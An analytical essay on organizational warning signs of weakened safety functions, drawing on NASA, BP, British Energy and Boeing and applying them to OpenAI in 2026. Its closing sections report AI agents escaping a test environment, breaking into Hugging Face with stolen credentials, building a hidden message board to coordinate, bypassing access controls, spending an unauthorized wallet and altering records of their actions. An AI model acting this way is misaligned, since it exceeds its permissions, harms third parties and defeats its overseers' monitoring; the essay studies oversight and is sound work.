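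The 2011 figures may not show that culture predicts performance, because Morrow and colleagues did not adjust them for performance in 2010. A site with many shutdowns one year may have many the next, and its workers may rate its culture badly because of the shutdowns. Nine aspects of culture together seemed to explain 48 percent of the differences in the next year's allegations, or 39 percent after a standard correction for using nine variables on only 63 sites. For the other six measures based on the regulator's data, the corrected figure was close to zero.

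The study also provides only indirect evidence about safety offices, because it measured workers' opinions rather than how many safety staff a site employed or whom they answered to. None of the outcomes was a disaster. Hopkins could argue that good structure produced both the good scores and the good performance, and the data could not rule that out.

Counting safety staff would also have problems. The most dangerous plants may need the largest safety offices, which could make large offices look harmful. *How do organizational structures impact operational safety?* argues that companies centralize their control of risk only after a major accident. If so, a simple comparison would also tend to find strong safety offices in companies with bad histories. A better study would follow similar plants over time, compare those that cut safety staff with those that did not, and count serious near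 misses as well as accidents.

### Cuts without a disaster

Organizations that weaken their safety function without having an accident seldom get a public inquiry, but accounts of the disasters mention a few. The director general responsible for the Nimrod team oversaw about 25 project teams, all in the same ministry and facing the same savings program. Haddon-Cave's chapter on the cuts concentrates on the Nimrod and does not compare it with the other teams' aircraft. A comparison might have shown whether the Nimrod team was unusually badly run or unlucky, or was in charge of an unusually dangerous old aircraft.

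Between the two accidents, NASA flew 87 missions in a row without losing a Shuttle, even though its safety office lacked its own money and authority. That could have happened even if the weak office made each launch much more dangerous. Suppose a strong office would have kept the risk of losing a Shuttle at 1 in 100 per flight, and the weak one doubled it. NASA would still have had about a 17 percent chance of 87 safe flights, compared with 42 percent under the strong office.

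The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Safety Culture* (2017) names Millstone in Connecticut and Davis-Besse in Ohio as the two worst cases of poor safety culture at American nuclear plants in about 20 years, but neither had a disaster. The group, a frequent critic of the industry, credits the Nuclear Regulatory Commission with getting many plant owners to repair their safety cultures. A weak safety function may do less harm when a regulator notices it and can force the company to fix it.

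## Which organizational changes give early warning?

In 1999, British nuclear inspectors told British Energy to stop cutting staff, although they saw no immediate danger at its power stations. They had found too few people for the work, unrecorded overtime, and employees who had left without trained replacements.

Regulators and boards can use changes like these to decide where to look. The changes are much less useful for predicting accidents, because many organizations go through them without having one.

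### How inspectors caught the cuts at British Energy

British Energy, which ran eight nuclear power stations, cut just over 1,000 jobs after it was privatized in 1996, according to Hansard (2000), the record of debates in Parliament. In 1997 and early 1998, the company's regulator, the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate, examined the company's procedure for managing the cuts and found it generally acceptable.

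Then smaller problems accumulated. The company submitted poor safety reviews, missed deadlines for promised modifications, and sometimes gave poor technical advice. Inspectors dealt with each problem separately until there were enough to suggest a common weakness. They then interviewed more than 250 people at the company and its contractors.

The Nuclear Information and Resource Service's *Petition to Intervene in License Transfer Proceeding* (2000) reproduces the audit. The group opposes nuclear power, but the inspectorate wrote the audit text. Managers had cut staff because they assumed privatization would reduce the workload, but it had not fallen at the subsidiary that ran the English stations. Contractors, some of whom had just left the company, filled the gap, and the remaining staff had to supervise them. In several key areas, the subsidiary depended on a single expert.

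The company's rules required managers to meet certain conditions, such as providing a trained replacement, before an employee could leave. Managers had weakened some of these conditions to open-ended promises to "provide training", and they sometimes signed the paperwork after the employee had left.

The inspectorate made 103 recommendations, according to *The strategy of closure* in Nuclear Engineering International. When a draft of the audit leaked, the inspectorate explained that "we cannot afford to wait until it is too late", the magazine reported. Nobody can tell whether the cuts would have led to an accident. Early warnings often have this problem, because acting on one removes the evidence that would show it was right.

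### Leading and lagging indicators

Most guidance on early warning comes from the oil and chemical industries. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, wrote one of the main guides, *Developing process safety indicators* (2006, also known as HSG254), with the chemical industry's trade association. In the guide, a lagging indicator shows when a safety measure has failed to produce the result a company wanted. A leading indicator comes from routine checks that people are doing the work needed for that result.

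Suppose a company inspects its equipment for wear to prevent worn parts from causing safety-critical equipment to break. The number of these breakdowns is a lagging indicator, and the share of equipment that staff inspect on schedule is a leading one. A lagging indicator can also count near misses and small failures, which happen often enough to be worth tracking.

HSE recommends at least one indicator of each type for every important safety measure, because the two can give conflicting results. If inspections are on time but equipment still breaks, the inspections are probably not working. If inspections are late but nothing breaks, HSE thinks the company is probably measuring the wrong activity.

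That last inference is risky when failures are rare. Before Challenger, O-ring damage would have been a better lagging indicator than lost Shuttles.

The guide also tells companies to set a tolerance for each leading indicator, the point at which senior managers must hear about a problem. The management team, not the person responsible for the activity, should set it. HSE prefers a few indicators to many, because busy managers lose interest in long lists.

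After the Texas City explosion, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board asked the American Petroleum Institute (API) and the United Steelworkers union to write a similar standard together. The resulting standard, API's *Recommended Practice 754* (RP 754), sorts indicators into four tiers. Tier 1 counts the more serious releases of hazardous material, and Tier 2 counts less serious ones. Both use standard definitions and are suitable for public reporting. Each company defines its own indicators for Tiers 3 and 4, which are for internal use.

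Tier 4 is the most forward-looking. Keim's examples, in testimony for the API, included whether a company closes its safety action items, completes training on schedule and carries out emergency drills. These measures are sensible, but none would show that a company had cut its safety office or moved it under a production manager. Outsiders see even less, because the tiers intended for the public mainly count things that have already gone wrong.

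The three unions helping to draft the standard withdrew in August 2009, according to a presentation by Keim, and the API published it the next year. In its *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2022), the U.S. Chemical Safety Board accepted a later edition as an adequate alternative to what it had requested. It regretted that the drafting committee had not included environmental groups, regulators or industries experienced in using such indicators.

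### Ten signs

The table lists ten organizational signs, most of which the standards leave out. The ratings are rough judgments based on a handful of cases.

| Sign | Case | Who could have seen it | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety staff fall behind the workload | Marshall before Challenger | NASA managers, Congress | High |
| Safety staff report to the managers they check | Marshall before Challenger | Anyone with an organization chart | High |
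| Safety money comes from the projects under review | NASA field centers, 1990 | Government auditors | Medium |
| Safety staff are missing from a decision | Challenger teleconference | People on the call | Medium |
| Managers waive the same requirement repeatedly | Booster joint, six flights in a row | Officials who signed | High |
| Safety actions are overdue | Texas City, 2004 | Refinery managers, BP executives | Medium |
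| Leaders change often | Texas City, 2001–2003 | Any employee | Low |
| Pay rewards the wrong kind of safety | BP before Texas City | Executives, the board | Low |
| The company removes checks | Boeing 737 line, 2017–2019 | The union, the FAA | Depends on the check |
| Staff have to report fewer problems | NASA, 1983 | Anyone who read the new rule | High |

Reduced reporting deserves a high rating as an early warning because the change is recorded in a dated document and affects every later decision. It is also easy to notice, because a reviewer only has to compare the old rule with the new one to see who will no longer hear about a problem.

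The Shuttle program had thousands of waivers, so the total was little help in judging any one danger. Repeated waivers of the same requirement are more worrying, especially if nobody does a new analysis each time. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *The Accident's Organizational Causes* reports that safety staff "frequently accepted critical risks" without supporting analysis, even when they had the tools to do one. A useful measure would therefore be the share of waivers that come with new evidence. It also matters who grants them. According to Warwick, Board member Stephen Turcotte said that "the programme should not be deciding its own margins".

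Missing safety staff are a bad sign, but their presence is only weakly reassuring. They attended the meetings about Columbia's wing and said little.

The Texas City refinery had nine plant managers from 1997 on, five of them between 2001 and 2003. A few weeks before the explosion, consultants told its leaders that they had "never seen an organization with such a history of leadership changes" in so short a time. Turnover alone is weak evidence of danger, even if it looks like a strong warning in hindsight, because companies replace managers for many reasons, including to fix a dangerous plant.

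Pay also gets a low rating as an early warning, mainly because the wrong incentives are so common. BP's incentive programs measured only personal safety, so a manager could earn the full safety bonus while the equipment deteriorated. Incentives show what managers have reason to care about, but not whether anything has changed recently.

When a company removes safety checks, a reviewer has to ask which danger each check covered and whether anyone else still looks for it. The number of checks removed is a poor guide to the risk. Investigators did not blame the large cuts in inspections at Boeing and NASA for the accidents that followed. Dropping a single check, the hazard analysis across the whole Shuttle, probably did more harm.

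Outsiders could have seen few of these signs without help. An organization chart or a list of former plant managers is fairly easy to get, but waivers and overdue actions are usually in internal records. Regulators with a right to inspect those records have a large advantage, as do unions, whose members see the changes at work.

Someone also has to act on the warning signs. The Texas City refinery was completing fewer of its process safety actions, and it had three major accidents in 2004. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that BP's executives still told the refinery to cut capital spending by 25 percent in the 2005 budget.

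### Staff compared with workload

A safety office can grow and still have fewer people for each product release. Suppose a company has 50 safety staff and releases 10 products a year, which gives it five staff per release. If it hires 10 more safety staff while its releases double to 20 a year, it has only three per release. It would need 100 safety staff to keep the original ratio.

A company could truthfully announce that it had expanded its safety team, but anyone checking whether the team could keep up would also need to know the number of releases.

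The ratio is still crude. A minor update takes less checking than a new product, and better tools or working conditions can let one person do more, as they did for Deming's inspector. So a 40 percent fall is a reason to ask how the staff are coping. If they are working long hours or skipping reviews, better tools probably don't explain the fall.

Overtime is therefore a useful second measure, although it can mislead too. British Energy's records showed that some staff worked a lot of overtime, and the true amount was higher because staff did not report all of it.

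*LC 36*, a 2026 inspection guide from the U.K. Office for Nuclear Regulation, tells inspectors to confirm that the people filling posts can realistically do the work, rather than rely on the posts being filled. It also lists indirect signs that a site is short of money for safety, such as delayed maintenance, unfunded safety improvements, and posts held for long periods by unqualified people.

### Reviewing a reorganization before it happens

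Chemical plants normally review the safety of a new valve or pipe before they install it. They can use the same process, called management of change, to review a merger, a round of layoffs or a new reporting line.

In 1992, fires killed five employees at Hickson & Welch, a chemical company in Castleford, England, while workers were cleaning a vessel that contained unstable sludge. After a recent reorganization, inexperienced team leaders had organized the cleaning, and they reported to an overworked manager. HSE's *Organisational change and major accident hazards* (2003) uses this case to argue that companies often analyze organizational changes less thoroughly than changes to equipment.

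The first of HSE's three recommended steps is to make a senior manager accountable for the safety of an organizational change and to arrange for independent experts to challenge the plan.

Managers then assess the risks of the change, partly by listing everyone it affects and everything those people do, including paperwork, informal jobs and emergency duties. They check that each task has a new owner with enough time and skill. They also test the new arrangement against likely emergencies. At Longford, managers could have used such a test to check who would recognize dangerously cold equipment once the engineers were in Melbourne.

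The last step is to carry out the change and monitor it. The company should start measuring things like overtime and maintenance backlogs beforehand, or it will have nothing to compare the later figures with. HSE warns that the effects may not appear for six months to a year, so a review in the first few weeks could easily miss them. Managers should be ready to reverse the change if it proves dangerous.

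For most British companies this is only guidance, but nuclear sites must follow a stricter rule. In August 1999 the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate added Condition 36 to all nuclear site licenses, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The operator must have enough money and staff to run the site safely. It must also control any organizational change that could affect safety, classify the change by its importance and document why it is safe. If the regulator orders a halt to a change, the operator cannot resume it without the regulator's consent.

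Under ONR's *Organisational change* (2024), an operator has to judge a change by the harm it could do if managers planned it or carried it out badly. This keeps a manager from calling a large change minor because the plan looks good. The guide also warns against "salami slicing", in which a company splits a major reorganization into small changes that each look harmless. The rules also cover changes to the board.

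ONR does not normally require a review when one person replaces another in the same job, but it expects one when several changes affect the same area. If these rules had applied to BP, each new plant manager at Texas City might not have triggered a review, but the refinery's series of new managers and departments probably would have.

BP's policy required managers to control the risks of organizational change, but managers at Texas City generally did not follow it. From 2001, the process safety staff belonged to a group that served the refinery and four chemical plants. BP moved them again when it stopped running these plants as one combined site. Managers discussed how these changes would affect safety but seldom put the changes through the formal review.

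Many other companies had no such policy. *Benchmarking MOC practices in the process industries* (Keren, West and Mannan, 2002) surveyed American chemical processing companies. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the survey found that only 44 percent of the companies' management of change programs covered organizational changes. Judging by BP, the share of companies that actually reviewed their reorganizations was probably lower.

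The survey is more than 20 years old, and companies now have more guidance, though that doesn't show that more of them follow it. Myers wrote in *Organizational Change Management* that the Center for Chemical Process Safety, an industry body, published a book on the subject in 2012, but also that most review systems had overlooked organizational changes. In 2025, the Nuclear Industry Safety Directors Forum issued a new edition of the British nuclear industry's guide, *Nuclear Baseline and the Management of Organisational Change*.

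An outsider can learn a lot by asking a company for the review of its last reorganization. If no review exists, nobody may have checked what happened to the safety staff's old tasks. A review should also be dated before the reorganization, which was not always the case at British Energy.

### How much does a sign raise the risk?

Even a good sign will be wrong most of the time if accidents are rare. Suppose that 2 percent of company-years include a serious accident, and that a certain sign is present before 80 percent of the accidents and in 30 percent of the quiet years. These numbers are assumptions, but they show how the calculation works. In 1,000 company-years, the results would be:

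| | Sign present | Sign absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| No accident | 294 | 686 | 980 |
| Total | 310 | 690 | 1,000 |
| Share with an accident | 5.2% | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The sign raises a company's estimated risk of an accident within a year from 2 percent to about 5 percent. A company with the sign is almost nine times as likely to have an accident as one without it, but about 95 percent of companies with the sign will not have one that year.

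That is enough to justify a closer look. A regulator who investigated every company with the sign would carry out about 19 reviews for each accident that was coming. Those reviews could be worthwhile if each takes a few weeks and a disaster could kill 15 people. Shutting down all 310 companies would be hard to justify, and a newspaper that predicted an accident at each would nearly always be wrong.

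The result depends heavily on how common the sign is in quiet years. If it were present in 60 percent of them instead of 30, the risk after seeing it would be only about 2.6 percent, barely above the starting point. Accident investigations cannot show how often the sign appears in quiet years. The 80 percent may also be too high, since investigators search a company's records much harder after a disaster than anyone does in an ordinary year.

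Several signs together are more informative than one. If a company showed two independent signs with the same assumed rates, its risk would rise to about 13 percent. But organizational signs often have a common cause. A merger can lead a company to cut staff, change the reporting line and replace its leaders within a few months, so those three signs together may be only slightly more informative than one.

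### Gaming and false reassurance

An indicator becomes less useful once people have a reason to improve the figure rather than the safety it is meant to measure. Consultants said Texas City had a "check the box" habit. Staff had marked the safety analysis for the trailers near the vent stack as complete, although nobody had done a significant hazard analysis. They had also marked an outdated startup procedure as current. A leading indicator that counted completed reviews would have shown no problem in either case.

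HSE's rule about tolerances partly addresses this problem by preventing the person doing the work from deciding how much delay is acceptable. But the management team may have its own reasons to accept delay, such as a cost target. An independent safety office would be a better judge, and it could also inspect the equipment for a sample of the completed items.

Procedures can be falsely reassuring too. In 1998 the inspectorate was fairly satisfied with British Energy's plan for managing the cuts, as long as the company applied it rigorously. A year later, an audit found that managers had not followed the rules strictly. The audit revealed more than the first inspections because it concentrated on the results of the process, while they had concentrated on the process itself.

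An accurate figure can be a poor warning sign if it measures the wrong thing. The number of quality inspectors at Boeing was a cause for concern in 2019 but had recovered by January 2024, the month the door plug blew out. The share of experienced employees would have been a better indicator.

Companies can test some of these measures against their own history. The Center for Chemical Process Safety runs a workshop on its *Process Safety Metrics* that teaches companies to check whether their Tier 3 and Tier 4 indicators have any "leading value", meaning that they change before more serious events do. A single company has too few disasters for such a test, but it may have enough small leaks. It could check, for example, whether leaks became more common in the year after it cut its maintenance inspectors.

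## Which of these warning signs appear at AI developers?

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, shows two of the ten signs fairly clearly. Its safety teams report to executives who also run the research those teams check, and the teams' leaders change often. Most of the other signs are hard to see from outside the company. OpenAI has also added several checks since the summer of 2026, so not every change has weakened its safety function.

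OpenAI's reorganizations are public enough to examine in some detail, but they can't show whether OpenAI is more careless than its competitors, because a company whose employees resign publicly will look worse than one whose employees leave quietly.

| Sign | At OpenAI | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Safety staff fall behind the workload | Not visible | Releases have sped up, but the number of safety staff is unclear |
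| Safety staff report to the managers they check | Present | The safety teams are part of the research organization |
| Safety money comes from the projects under review | Not visible | One team reportedly never got the computing power it was due |
| Safety staff are missing from a decision | Not visible | An advisory group has a role on paper |
| Managers waive the same requirement repeatedly | Not visible | It is unclear how often leaders reject safety advice |
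| Safety actions are overdue | Not visible | The evidence would be in internal records |
| Leaders change often | Present | Several left in the summer of 2026 |
| Pay rewards the wrong kind of safety | Not visible | The terms of executives' bonuses are unclear |
| The company removes checks | Mixed | OpenAI closed teams but added reviews and outside assessors |
| Staff have to report fewer problems | Mixed | OpenAI fired three safety researchers, and the two sides disagree about why |

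The table marks no sign as absent. This is partly unfair to OpenAI, because one leaked memo can show that a sign is present, while ruling one out usually requires internal records.

### What the closed teams did

Since 2024, OpenAI has closed three teams whose work related to safety and, according to a disputed report, a fourth. Two of these teams had names that referred to artificial general intelligence (AGI) or to something beyond it. AGI means a single AI system as smart as any person.

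| Team | Main task | What happened | Where the work went |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Research on controlling AI much smarter than people | OpenAI closed it in May 2024 | Research teams |
| AGI Readiness | Advice to executives and the board on preparing for AGI | OpenAI closed it in October 2024 | The chief economist's group and other teams |
| Mission Alignment | Promoting OpenAI's mission | OpenAI closed it in early 2026 | Other teams |
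| Preparedness | Assessing catastrophic risks from OpenAI's models | The Financial Times reported that it closed in July 2026, which OpenAI denies | Specialists who report to the head of safety |

Superalignment was a research group, so closing it was quite different from closing a safety office. OpenAI said it would integrate the group's work more closely with its research teams (Axios, *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands*, 2024). Both leaders left that week. One, Ilya Sutskever, wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI safely. The other, Jan Leike, wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*, 2024). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with Leike that the company had a lot more to do. Its president, Greg Brockman, said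 OpenAI was willing to delay releases over safety concerns.

Leike also complained that OpenAI had put too little computing power into safety research. AI researchers need computing power much as NASA's safety engineers needed money for tests. When OpenAI set up the team in 2023, it promised 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that the team never received it. OpenAI closed the team in 2024, when most of the four years remained, but these early reports suggest that it was not on course to keep the promise.

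A safety leader's departure is not always a protest. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's head of AGI Readiness, gave a much friendlier account of leaving. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he explained that he wanted more freedom to publish, wanted to be less biased, and had already told executives and the board much of what he thought the company needed to do. He was pleased that OpenAI was investing more in safety culture. He also wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI, but he doubted that OpenAI's leaders would disagree. A company spokesperson told NBC DFW that OpenAI fully supported his decision.

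But OpenAI may still have lost something by closing Brundage's team. His teams had started the company's program for having outsiders look for flaws in its models, and had led the work on its first system cards, the documents that describe a model's tests and risks. He also advised the board directly. When he left, he was arranging to transfer some projects to the new Mission Alignment team. OpenAI closed that team about 16 months later and moved its seven employees elsewhere, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, whose author discloses that his boyfriend works at Anthropic, a competitor. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became OpenAI's "chief futurist" and resigned that July, Gizmodo reported.

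It is unclear who has those projects now. The work of NASA's crew safety panel disappeared in a similar way. A company can lose a task through a series of reasonable transfers without anyone deciding to drop it.

### Preparedness and the argument against silos

OpenAI's Preparedness team is the closest match for NASA's safety offices, because its job was to work out whether the company's models were dangerous and how to contain them. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had split the work among senior staff in existing teams and described the change as streamlining before a stock market listing. A spokesperson answered, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team", and said that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and self-improving AI all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

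The two accounts agree that different specialists are responsible for different risks, but disagree about whether those specialists still form a team.

AI companies usually defend such changes with a version of "safety is everyone's job". Axios reported that when OpenAI closed its Superalignment team, Google and Meta had also spread out their safety staff, and all three argued that safety work should happen throughout the company instead of in a separate team. Critics replied that a dedicated team is better able to get resources and be included in decisions.

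The companies have a point, especially about research. People who train a model can change how it behaves, while a separate team may only get to describe the problem afterward. For much the same reason, Naval Reactors makes its engineers responsible for safety. But someone who isn't responsible for the schedule still has to judge the result.

OpenAI's arrangement for catastrophic risks could work like the Census Bureau's arrangement for Deming's statisticians, who worked in separate divisions but had the support of a senior statistician. For that, Jain would need to control the specialists' promotion and make the final decision on their assessments. If their team leaders control both, the arrangement is closer to BP's after it dispersed Amoco's safety staff.

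Someone also has to look for dangers that cross specialties. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment. The agents used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a hub for AI developers, to get information they needed for a task. The incident combined weak containment, hacking skill, and agents that pursued their task in a way their developers had not intended. A cybersecurity specialist could have measured the hacking skill correctly and still missed the danger. The Shuttle program left a similar gap when it limited hazard analysis to one subsystem at a time.

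Constantin argues that no single team at OpenAI now has the whole picture. OpenAI would presumably answer that Jain does, which is reasonable if she has enough staff of her own to compare the specialists' findings.

### Safety under research

The change in reporting lines is better documented than what happened to Preparedness. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI merged its safety and research teams in July 2026 under Mia Glaese, who took the new post of vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving after about two years in the job, and Jain replaced him on an interim basis. By Stan's count, this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organization under a research leader.

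According to *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, aidatumpoint's commentary in a little-known newsletter, Glaese reports to Mark Chen, the chief research officer. The commentary argues that this reporting line matters more than the number of people who have left. NASA's history supports that view, because Marshall's head of reliability and quality assurance, whatever his abilities, was poorly placed to challenge his own boss's hardware.

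The merger could also improve safety. Glaese already led OpenAI's work on alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals their users intend. With authority over research as well, she could fix safety problems early without having to persuade another department. But the same person then has to deliver new models and judge whether they are safe. The officer who led the Nimrod team had a similar pair of jobs, and the safety work suffered. Naval Reactors combines the jobs more successfully, but it has an independent division that sets operating limits.

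The leaders of OpenAI's safety work have also changed quickly. Besides Heidecke and Achiam, those who left over the summer included Sandhini Agarwal, who had previously led safety teams, and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, who had been at the company less than a year, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). The turnover coincided with the merger and the reported changes to Preparedness, so the three changes should probably count as only one or two warning signs.

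### More releases, and an unknown number of staff

In his memo to staff about the merger, Chen, OpenAI's research chief, wrote that demands on safety were increasing because the company was training models much faster, and that "release cycles have come down greatly in turn". By his account, safety staff had more to check and less time for each check. NASA's safety offices had the same problem as the Shuttle's flight rate rose.

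We lack figures for how many people do the checking at AI developers. The best-known count comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, who told Fortune (2024) that about 16 people were left of the roughly 30 who had worked on AGI safety there. He did not think anyone had planned this, and said it was "just people sort of individually giving up". That is a large fall, and Marshall's safety offices also shrank through attrition before Challenger. But Kokotajlo had left OpenAI in April 2024, four months before the interview, and he counted only people working on AGI safety, so OpenAI could have been hiring other kinds of safety staff at the same time.

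A count from 2024 is also weak evidence about OpenAI in late 2026, because the company may since have hired many safety staff or automated enough of their testing to keep up. Chen's memo is a good reason to ask how many safety staff OpenAI now has and how many models they assess, but it does not show that the staff have fallen behind.

### Three dismissals

In October 2026, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave few details.

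The researchers give a different account. Korbak said OpenAI told him it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, an independent nonprofit the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure AI systems can still be monitored. According to a letter from the three researchers, he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

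These accounts may describe the same events, since a researcher could break a confidentiality policy by telling an outside investigator something important about safety. In that case, the dispute is over whether the policy was reasonable and whether OpenAI would have enforced it as strictly in another department.

The researchers wrote in their letter that they feared the way OpenAI had communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement. If they are right, the case bears on the last sign in the table, staff having to report fewer problems. Unlike NASA's 1983 change, which was a written rule that anyone could read, fear of speaking up isn't recorded in a document. It took a survey to reveal similar worries among Boeing's authorized representatives.

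If OpenAI is right, the dismissals are much weaker evidence about its safety function. Companies have to protect secrets, and an AI developer's secrets could help criminals as well as competitors. But colleagues who don't know exactly what the three did may still become more cautious with outside investigators than the policy requires. An anonymous survey of OpenAI's safety staff would be better evidence of whether this has happened than either side's statements.

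### Who can delay a model?

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group made up of leaders from different parts of the company recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision to approve or reject these recommendations, and a board committee oversees those decisions.

This arrangement is weaker than SUBSAFE, in which the technical authority or the safety office can keep a submarine in port. OpenAI's advisory group can advise against a release, but the executives who want the release can overrule it. The board committee is therefore the main independent check. It needs to learn about rejected advice before the release, and its members need enough expertise to disagree with the people who built the model.

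The framework does restrict OpenAI's leaders in some ways. OpenAI promises not to release a model that reaches the "High" level of dangerous capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the "Critical" level, it also promises safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. But the leaders these promises are supposed to restrain also decide what counts as sufficient.

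A second policy, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, covers the company's legal duties, including those under the European Union's AI Act. The two policies overlap and may define catastrophic risk differently. This is reasonable, since OpenAI wants its own policy to go beyond the law in places. But NASA's reporting rules were scattered before Challenger, which is a reason to keep such policies together.

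In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, OpenAI paused frontier training while it worked on its safeguards, and the extra monitoring raised the computing power needed during development by 20 percent.

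That involved significant expense and delay, and NASA did nothing comparable about foam before Columbia. But OpenAI acted after the Hugging Face incident, which it named as one of its two reasons. It is hard to know whether OpenAI would have acted on the possible Critical rating alone, without a break-in that had already embarrassed the company.

### The checks OpenAI has added

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally, these documents would amount to safety cases like those in other dangerous industries. OpenAI compared itself with aviation and nuclear power, and admitted that matching their rigor would be difficult because each new level of capability brings new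 complexity.

By November, OpenAI also had staged reviews. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* describes two that a model has to pass, one before it moves from research to use by employees and another before its public release. Employees can give a capable model access to valuable systems long before the public sees it, so the earlier review covers a danger that a release review would miss.

The Nimrod's safety case failed because the people preparing it assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. An AI developer could make the same mistake if the researchers who want to continue a training run also write the argument for continuing it. Useful evidence that OpenAI avoids this mistake would be a run that it stopped or changed because the safety case was not good enough.

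OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks the models running on the company's research computers and halts their output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The output also stops if the system itself fails. This is a sensible design because it doesn't depend on people noticing that the safeguard has broken. The harder question is who can decide to intervene, and whether a fairly junior employee could do so without asking a manager whose project would lose time.

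The outside assessors may be more important. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce would examine the company's models, safeguards and monitoring from the inside. The three dismissed researchers had urged OpenAI a month earlier to keep its promise to let in outside monitors, and it has now begun to do so. The protocols for these assessments cover discussions with employees, conflicts of interest, disputes and publication.

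These assessors are much more independent than Boeing's authorized representatives, because they work for other organizations and have their own expertise. They are more like the Aerospace Corporation. But OpenAI chose the first four, and an assessor who finds a problem still needs OpenAI's leaders to act on it. If OpenAI ends an assessment early or declines to renew one, outsiders will have a fairly visible warning sign, which they seldom get from changes to an internal team.

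Anthropic also delayed its next training run in November 2026. The delay is evidence that a leading developer will accept a slower schedule, but it is weaker evidence of how much power Anthropic's safety staff have, because executives can decide to wait whether or not anyone could have forced them to. A delay that the safety staff imposed over the executives' objections would be much stronger evidence of that power.

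## Where do the precedents not fit AI developers?

Several warning signs are harder to interpret at AI developers than at NASA, BP or Boeing, because AI developers' teams change constantly, software does part of the checking, and many of their safety staff do research. These differences hardly weaken the case for an independent check. AI developers also have few settled standards and no outside investigators like those who examine air crashes, which strengthens the case.

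Unlike the O-rings and door plugs in the older cases, AI agents can try to interfere with an inspection, and some have already tried to alter the records of what they did.

### Staff who invent the tests

An inspector at Boeing can compare a bolt with a drawing, but a safety researcher at an AI developer may have to invent the test, decide which results would be worrying, and judge whether the model would behave the same way outside the test. OpenAI's governance framework describes part of the company's approach to assessing risks as still in its early stages. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) notes that effective safety standards for a new technology have often taken decades to develop. It also cites the International AI Safety Report, by 96 experts, which found that AI lacked the numerical risk estimates available in other safety-critical fields.

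Moving these researchers into a product team may therefore do less harm than putting NASA's inspectors under the managers they checked. Similarly, closing OpenAI's Superalignment team was different from closing a safety office.

The older disasters also involved dangers that no standard covered. NASA had no launch rule on joint temperature, and Boeing found "no real requirement violation" after a test pilot struggled with MCAS. The lack of a rule helped the people who wanted to go ahead. AI developers face dangers without a standard much of the time. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) argues that without a mature standard, industry practice becomes the baseline. Independence then matters more, because a checker who can't cite a rule has to rely on judgment and standing.

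Who decides what counts as a safe result, and whether they decide before seeing it, matters more than which team a researcher belongs to. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of what AI policy researchers borrow from nuclear regulation, describes a proposal to make developers show that certain risks stay below thresholds set in advance. Safety cases could also help, since they require an argument that a system is safe even where there is no checklist. Britain's nuclear industry introduced them in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026).

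### The first incident records

Refinery engineers know that towers can overfill, and aircraft designers know that sensors fail. Until 2026, AI developers had far fewer recorded failures to learn from. By 16 October of that year, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehavior by its AI agents (models that carry out tasks with little supervision), according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026).

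In June, one agent got around the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. Another made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it. In its written reasoning, it considered whether it had permission, then treated the money as "effectively abandoned". Most of the 19 cases happened in May or June, and OpenAI found or disclosed them months later. Anthropic has reported similar incidents, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*.

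In the most serious case, the break-in at Hugging Face, a warning got lost much as warnings did before the older disasters. The agents had turned a server for software packages into a message board for notes to each other. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team noticed some of this activity in late May, along with forbidden internet access. When the agents' heavy use crashed the server on 4 July, the leaders handling the problem did not know about the message board. Staff rebuilt the server, which happened to erase the board, and the tests resumed. By 8 July the agents had a new board, and on 11 July they were running commands on Hugging Face's servers.

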